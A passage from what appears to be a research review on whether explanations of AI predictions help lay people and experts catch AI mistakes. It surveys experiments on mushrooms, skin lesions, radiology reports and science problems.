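Non-experts, who had named only 6 to 8 percent of the birds correctly on their own, depended almost entirely on the AI. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer about 26 percentage points less often if the photographs didn't match. Because the AI was right about half of the birds, this accounts for nearly all of the 12-point fall in their accuracy. The mismatched photographs made them doubt correct answers that they couldn't verify themselves.

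The photographs had a different effect when the AI was wrong. Experts who had named a bird correctly kept their answer 57 percent of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's suggestion, but only 29 percent of the time if they did. Mismatched photographs helped experts notice the AI's mistake, while three photographs of the same species made the wrong answer look convincing even to them.

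An explanation that looks wrong can be useful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues give the example of an AI that mistakes churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person who compares the photograph with the examples the AI offers as similar can see what went wrong. This works because most people can recognise the food, and someone who couldn't would learn nothing from the comparison.

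The bird experiment shows that faulty explanations can harm lay people, but not whether people would have done better with the AI's answer alone, because everyone saw an explanation. Faulty explanations probably did not cause the failure on forest cover. For a simple additive model, feature contributions follow almost directly from the model's formula, so there is little room for error, and the failure appeared before Wang and Yin added a more complex model. The same methods also did better on recidivism. Errors would have to be much worse on forest cover to explain the difference, and nothing in the results suggests that they were.

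### When the explanation has little to add

An accurate explanation that people read carefully may still contain nothing that would improve their decisions. Guo and colleagues offer a way to check this before running an experiment. Let $R$ be the best average score that an ideal decision maker could reach with certain information. If $X$ is the details of the case, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Z$ is an explanation computed from the two, then

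$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision maker, who would already have drawn every useful conclusion from the case and the prediction. This resembles the theorem by Chen, Feng and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues are more interested in how far real people fall short of the ideal. Explanations can help people use information that they would otherwise have missed. The most that there is to gain is

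$$R_X - R_{A}$$

where $A$ is the decision that people make without the explanation, and $R_A$ is the best score that an ideal decision maker could get from knowing only those decisions.

Suppose the details of a forest patch are enough to classify 85 percent of patches correctly, and people's decisions with the prediction alone contain enough information to get 81 percent right. An explanation can then add at most about 4 points. Under the assumptions used earlier, Wang and Yin's forest experiment could reliably detect only improvements of 5.6 points or more, so it would probably miss the benefit of even a perfect explanation.

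Guo and colleagues applied this method to the hotel-review experiment and to one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. The explanations' measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points, and even explanations written by experts made no difference. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so they had little to gain.

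People are much worse at spotting fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the information an ideal reader could have gotten from the text. All the explanations raised their accuracy.

Explanations helped on the task that people were bad at and did nothing on the one they could already do, which is nearly the reverse of what Wang and Yin found. If the same rule held for forests, explanations should have been especially useful there, because lay people presumably learn very little from elevation and slope by themselves. Perhaps people who follow a good forest model already get most of the benefit. Or the gain on hotel reviews may have had little to do with what the explanations contained, since random highlights produced most of it.

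Guo and colleagues also use their method to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must let people verify a prediction. An explanation might give people no direct information about the right answer and still prompt them to make better use of what they know. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable could lead a doctor to examine the patient more carefully. This seems right, but it offers little hope for lay decision makers, who have less relevant knowledge to use.

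The account also covers only the quality of decisions. A lack of useful content cannot explain why participants' understanding of the forest model often failed to improve, because a contribution chart clearly contains information about how a model works.

### Failures among experienced users

If missing expertise is the only cause, explanations should help experts. The conjectures claim only that people need expertise to benefit from explanations, not that expertise is enough. But if experts fail as often as lay people and in the same way, a lack of expertise explains very little.

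*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the same failure in the screening of proposals for new health projects. In the study, 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations from a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, either by itself or with a written rationale. The researchers compared the decisions with those of an expert panel.

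Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that the AI's recommendation alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the rationales had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection, and led evaluators to reject more proposals that the expert panel would have kept. The researchers think the rationales replaced the evaluators' own checking.

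Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54 percent for people who worked alone. The rationales therefore can't have raised agreement much overall, and they seem mainly to have changed which recommendations people followed.

Wright and Okoone both describe all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports 72 experts and 156 "non-expert community screeners". The overall result could therefore largely reflect the behavior of non-experts, who made up about two-thirds of the participants. But the AI seems to have influenced the experts too. In an earlier version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that its rationales influenced subjective judgments "across all expertise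 levels".

The study is a limited test of the conjectures because its rationales were persuasive prose written by a language model, quite unlike a chart of feature contributions. The panel's opinion could also be wrong, since nobody yet knew which projects would succeed. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, nevertheless recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen new ideas, because rationales reduce independent checking.

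Experts also accept an AI's reasons when there is no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

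These specialists had the knowledge to compare the agent's reasons with their own. Both options were defensible, so they may have made the comparison and found the agent's reasons good. The experiment therefore shows that experts defer to an AI, but not that they miss its mistakes.

DeStefano and colleagues found a different kind of failure among employees who decided how many products to send to each of a company's shops. When these employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations and performed better with a model they could not interpret than with an equally good one that they could. Interviews suggested that employees who could see how a model worked sometimes rejected its recommendations because they overestimated their own understanding, which the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting".

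The employees' knowledge led them to reject more good recommendations without catching enough bad ones to make up for it. Lay people are less likely to fail this way because they have fewer reasons of their own to overrule a model.

Experts can thus fail by accepting plausible reasons for a bad answer, as the bird experts did when all three photographs matched, or by trusting their own reasons too much. Neither failure contradicts the own-rationale conjecture, because the reasons an expert has can still be bad. But they do rule out the stronger claim that explanations work whenever the user knows the subject. Knowledge still seems to help a good deal. In the bird experiment, experts reached 55 to 57 percent accuracy with the AI, compared with 43 to 46 percent for non-experts. The AI was right only half the time, so the experts did better than the AI alone and the non-experts did worse.

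### What would tell the accounts apart

Experiments that shorten the explanation, teach people the subject, or pay more for correct answers would help to distinguish between these accounts. There is already some evidence on each change, though none from the forest task. Showing people fewer weights made no significant difference in the wine and mushroom study, which is weak evidence against the accounts that attribute the failure to length. The butterfly lesson made people respond to whether a highlight was in a sensible place, as the own-rationale conjecture predicts.

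Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found something similar with difficult questions that people could decline to answer. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so participants could have improved just by becoming more suspicious of all advice. The study also tested advice rather than explanations. To show that pay makes explanations more useful, an experiment would have to include good advice as well, and compare people who saw explanations with people who didn't.

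The table shows how each change should affect an explanation's benefit, which is how much better people tell right predictions from wrong ones with the explanation than with the prediction alone. The effects listed for each account are those expected if it were the only cause, although several could operate at once.

| Account | Shorter explanation | Teaching the subject | More pay for accuracy |
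|---|---|---|---|
| Too much effort to read | More benefit | More benefit, as terms become familiar | More benefit |
| Too much for working memory | More benefit | More benefit, as people learn to group features | Little change |
| No own rationale to compare | Little change | More benefit | Little change |
| No engagement with explanations | Little change | Little change | More benefit, if people start to read them |
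| Presence taken as a sign of competence | Little change | Little change, though people may accept fewer mistakes | Little change, unless people begin to examine the content |
| Confident misreading | Little change, or less benefit if more is left open | Some benefit, if people notice implausible readings | Little change, because people think they understand |
| Wrong explanation | Little change | Some benefit, as people notice errors | Little change |
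| Little useful content | Little change | Little change, or less benefit as people need the explanation less | Little change |

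## Cases where explanations helped people without expertise

In a few experiments, explanations helped people who knew little about the subject. These results are unusual, because adding an explanation to an AI's prediction generally improves performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation. The explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The gain was 0.05 in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias (too small to distinguish from zero) and 0.28 in those with the highest.

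If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about 1.4 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,900 people per group, more than any of the experiments below had. So when a smaller experiment finds a clear benefit, either the explanation was unusually good or chance made it look better than it was.

### Photographs of look-alike mushrooms

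Many edible mushrooms have poisonous look-alikes. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, had 501 people gather mushrooms for a stew in an online game. A fictitious phone app used a real image-recognition model to list each mushroom's possible species, how likely each one was, and whether it was edible. Players then decided whether to pick the mushroom.

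One group used the app without explanations. A second also saw the most similar photograph of each species on the list. A third saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that influenced the model, and a fourth saw heatmaps labelled with mushroom features. Similar photographs improved decisions the most.

The explanations also seem to have helped when the model was wrong. According to JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the research team's own account, the researchers sorted the explanations in advance by whether they looked reassuring or raised concerns. For two of the mushrooms that the model got wrong, the similar photographs raised concerns, and players who saw these photographs made the right choice about those mushrooms much more often than players who didn't.

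Suppose the app's first suggestion is an edible parasol and its second is a deadly death cap. If the mushroom looks more like the photograph of the death cap, a player can leave it alone without knowing anything about either species. The photographs are correctly labeled, so they give the player facts that don't come from the model, as the similar cases with true answers did in the study of incomes and professions.

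In two earlier experiments, people also made more correct decisions when they saw heatmaps together with similar photographs. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues tested 410 people online (*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*), and Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) used data from 328 visitors to an art festival (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*). Most festival visitors who saw the explanations said they had looked mainly at the photographs.

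The online experiment also tested people's knowledge of mushrooms, and those who knew more did not perform detectably better. This would make sense if the photographs gave everyone something to compare the prediction with, which lay people lack according to the own-rationale conjecture. But the result doesn't test that conjecture directly, because it concerns people's overall performance rather than how much the explanations helped them. The researchers had also picked only species with look-alikes, which may be too hard for most amateurs to identify.

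The photographs put more on the screen, which is weak evidence against the working-memory conjecture. But people can compare two pictures at a time without remembering much.

It is unclear how often the photographs would expose a mistake in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose some mushrooms whose explanations raised concerns. They also used the model's internal representations to find similar images, so the method was not strictly model-agnostic.

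### When every example agrees with the AI

Similar pictures were less useful for judging moles. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 623 lay people judged whether skin images showed melanoma. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

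| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation helped by the measure in the last column, but the text, heatmaps and similar images all helped more than the prediction alone when the AI was right and did more harm when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the text would raise people's average accuracy more than the prediction alone would whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. Following the AI every time would have given 83 percent accuracy, while people with AI help averaged 76 percent.

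The similar images all came from the category the AI predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, people saw only melanomas and had no harmless moles to compare with the one in question. The mushroom app showed a photograph for each likely species, so its users could see the alternatives. This may be why similar pictures helped people catch mistakes about mushrooms but not about moles, although the tasks differed in other ways too. When the AI was wrong, the 2.4-point difference between showing similar images and showing the prediction alone could also be due to chance, since each person saw only two mistakes.

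*PCNN* (2023) compared two ways of helping people judge whether a model had identified a bird correctly. People saw five similar photographs, either all of the species the model had chosen or each of a different likely species. The paper concludes that showing several likely species makes people more accurate.

Even good examples help newcomers only if they can see the relevant differences. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), three similar pictures helped people notice when a model had confused a stick insect with a chameleon, but not when it had confused two breeds of corgi. Most people would probably have similar trouble telling a harmless mole from a melanoma.

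### Words in a radiology report

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some people had no AI, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw a prediction with a one-sentence explanation. The explanation named the words that mattered most, such as "normal" and "clear" in a sentence about a healthy ear. These words came from the weights of a linear model, so the explanation was close to a feature contribution explanation, though not model-agnostic.

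Each person judged one sentence. Three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers used the majority's answer. They used the answers from the group without AI to find sentences that lay people tend to get wrong. The table shows how often the majority was right about those sentences when people had AI help.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
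| AI right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| AI wrong | 25% | 50% |

Accuracy therefore rose even when the AI was wrong, at least on sentences that people without AI also got wrong. Genc and colleagues give no separate figure for sentences that people got right without AI but the AI got wrong, where explanations could do the most harm by leading people to abandon a correct answer. Across all sentences that people got right without AI, the estimated effect of explanations was positive but not statistically significant. That estimate combines right and wrong AI predictions, so it could hide some harm.

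The result for wrong predictions also rests on few sentences. The correlations Genc and colleagues report imply only about 50 majority answers for cases where both the AI and the people working without it were wrong, roughly 25 with explanations and 25 without. The rise from 25 to 50 percent would then be about six more correct answers.

Some of the explanations for wrong predictions looked irrelevant even to people without medical training. For example, the AI treated words such as "left" and "canal" as signs of an abnormal finding. This fits the own-rationale conjecture, because people could compare the AI's reasons with their own, which can come from ordinary knowledge of language. The explanations were also short and plain, so the effort and working-memory conjectures would predict success too.

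About 18 percent of the participants worked in health care, and participants rated their own healthcare literacy close to 4 out of 5 on average. Those with higher ratings tended to make more accurate decisions.

Explanations seemed to help more on sentences that people without AI felt less sure about, nearly doubling the odds of a correct answer on those and raising them by about a quarter on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for biographies, where explanations helped most on easy cases. According to the radiology paper's abstract, explanations also worked better when the AI was confident, but in the results they doubled the odds of a correct answer when the AI was less confident and barely changed them when it was more confident. Based on the paper's standard errors, neither the difference by how sure people felt nor the difference by AI confidence is statistically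 significant, so they are weak evidence about when explanations help.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), people judged whether an AI had correctly solved hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model wrote the explanations, which were not among the four kinds Wang and Yin tested.

The study assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The last column covers only problems that people said they could not solve.

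| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments on problems people could not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.9% |

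People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. One-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. This fits the own-rationale conjecture, since an argument against the answer gives people a reason to doubt it that they might not have thought of themselves.

The paper's figures show that full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did, contrary to its claim that only two-sided arguments truly improved this ability. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers people accepted was 21 points in both groups, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer. On problems people couldn't solve, full reasoning did slightly better than two-sided arguments. The clearest advantage of two-sided arguments was that people who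 saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so a difference in overall accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The difference between two-sided arguments and the answer alone was 6.6 points. It was 10 points on the problems people couldn't solve, but that difference is based on fewer judgments.

The effort and working-memory conjectures don't easily explain why the full reasoning helped, because it is raw text that the model produced while working on the problem. People rated it the least helpful explanation for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But they accepted only 36 percent of answers when they found the reasoning unhelpful, compared with 87 percent when they found it helpful. They were acting on a weak sign of a mistake, since the paper's percentages imply that the AI was wrong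 on about 56 percent of the answers whose reasoning people found unhelpful and 45 percent of the others.

The researchers recruited high-school graduates because they wanted participants who knew the basics of the subjects but couldn't check the answers themselves. They argue that people without that background would find every explanation equally hard to interpret. For example, someone who has never studied chemistry may get little from two arguments about a chemical reaction.

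### Attempts to repair the methods

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tried to make counterfactuals usable for lay people by giving a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. In their experiment, 236 people estimated house prices after seeing an AI's estimate. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges.

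Only people who saw ranges made significantly more accurate estimates than people with no explanation. Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. Ranges also did not help people predict the AI's estimates for new houses, so there is no sign that they understood the model better. When people could choose whether they or the AI should estimate the price, those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often. The AI tended to be more accurate than they were, so following it more closely may account for much of the improvement.

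Another idea is to explain unfamiliar concepts by analogy with everyday ones. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He et al., 2024) tested this with 280 non-experts who looked for skin cancer with help from an imperfect AI. The analogies did not make people's reliance on the AI more appropriate. They should have helped if unfamiliar terms were the main obstacle, though they also gave people more to read. Someone can learn from an analogy what an irregular border is and still not know whether a particular mole has one, or whether it matters in that case.

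In *Selective Explanations*, Lai and colleagues (2023) showed people only the model's reasons that they, or a panel of similar people, would consider relevant. This reduced overreliance and improved decisions in some conditions, but part of the benefit came from asking people for their own input, which resembles prompting them to think before they see an AI's answer. The method also requires someone who can tell which reasons are relevant. For the forest task, a designer would probably need foresters, because a panel of lay people might discard whatever they did not recognise.

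Designers can also tell people about the model's weaknesses before they start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI's predictions about skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. The groups differed only in their introduction to the AI. One saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group saw both and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

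This warning was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of single predictions matched the AI's actual performance. It is unclear from the paper's abstract whether the match became closer. Which 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. People's calibration also didn't improve steadily as they worked through the cases, perhaps because they never learned the true diagnoses.

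The ratings also don't show whether people would make better decisions. To apply the warning to a single case, a person would need to notice that the photograph was blurred or badly lit, which most people can do.

### Clues that people can use without training

The explanations that best helped people catch mistakes gave them a clue they could recognise without expertise: a mushroom that looked like the wrong photograph, an irrelevant word, or an argument against the answer. These results support a weaker form of the own-rationale conjecture, in which people need something to compare the prediction with but don't have to supply it themselves. They also weaken the claim that lay people can't catch mistakes because they won't read explanations or can't remember them.

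As with the forester's judgments, how useful such a clue is depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the study of mathematics and science problems, people who saw two-sided arguments rejected 53 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. They did better than if they had accepted every answer, because the AI was right only half the time. If it had been right 80 percent of the time, the same rejection rates would have meant judging about 65 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 80 percent for accepting them all. An explanation that helps in an experiment where the AI is often wrong may therefore help people less when they use a more accurate AI.

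A forest patch described by numbers offers few clues of this kind. For a patch at 3,100 metres, a nearest-neighbour explanation might list a spruce patch at 3,050 metres and a pine patch at 2,900 metres, but a newcomer can't tell which one resembles it in the ways that matter. Photographs of patches with each likely type of tree might help more if the person also had a photograph of the patch in question, though that photograph alone might show them which trees grow there.
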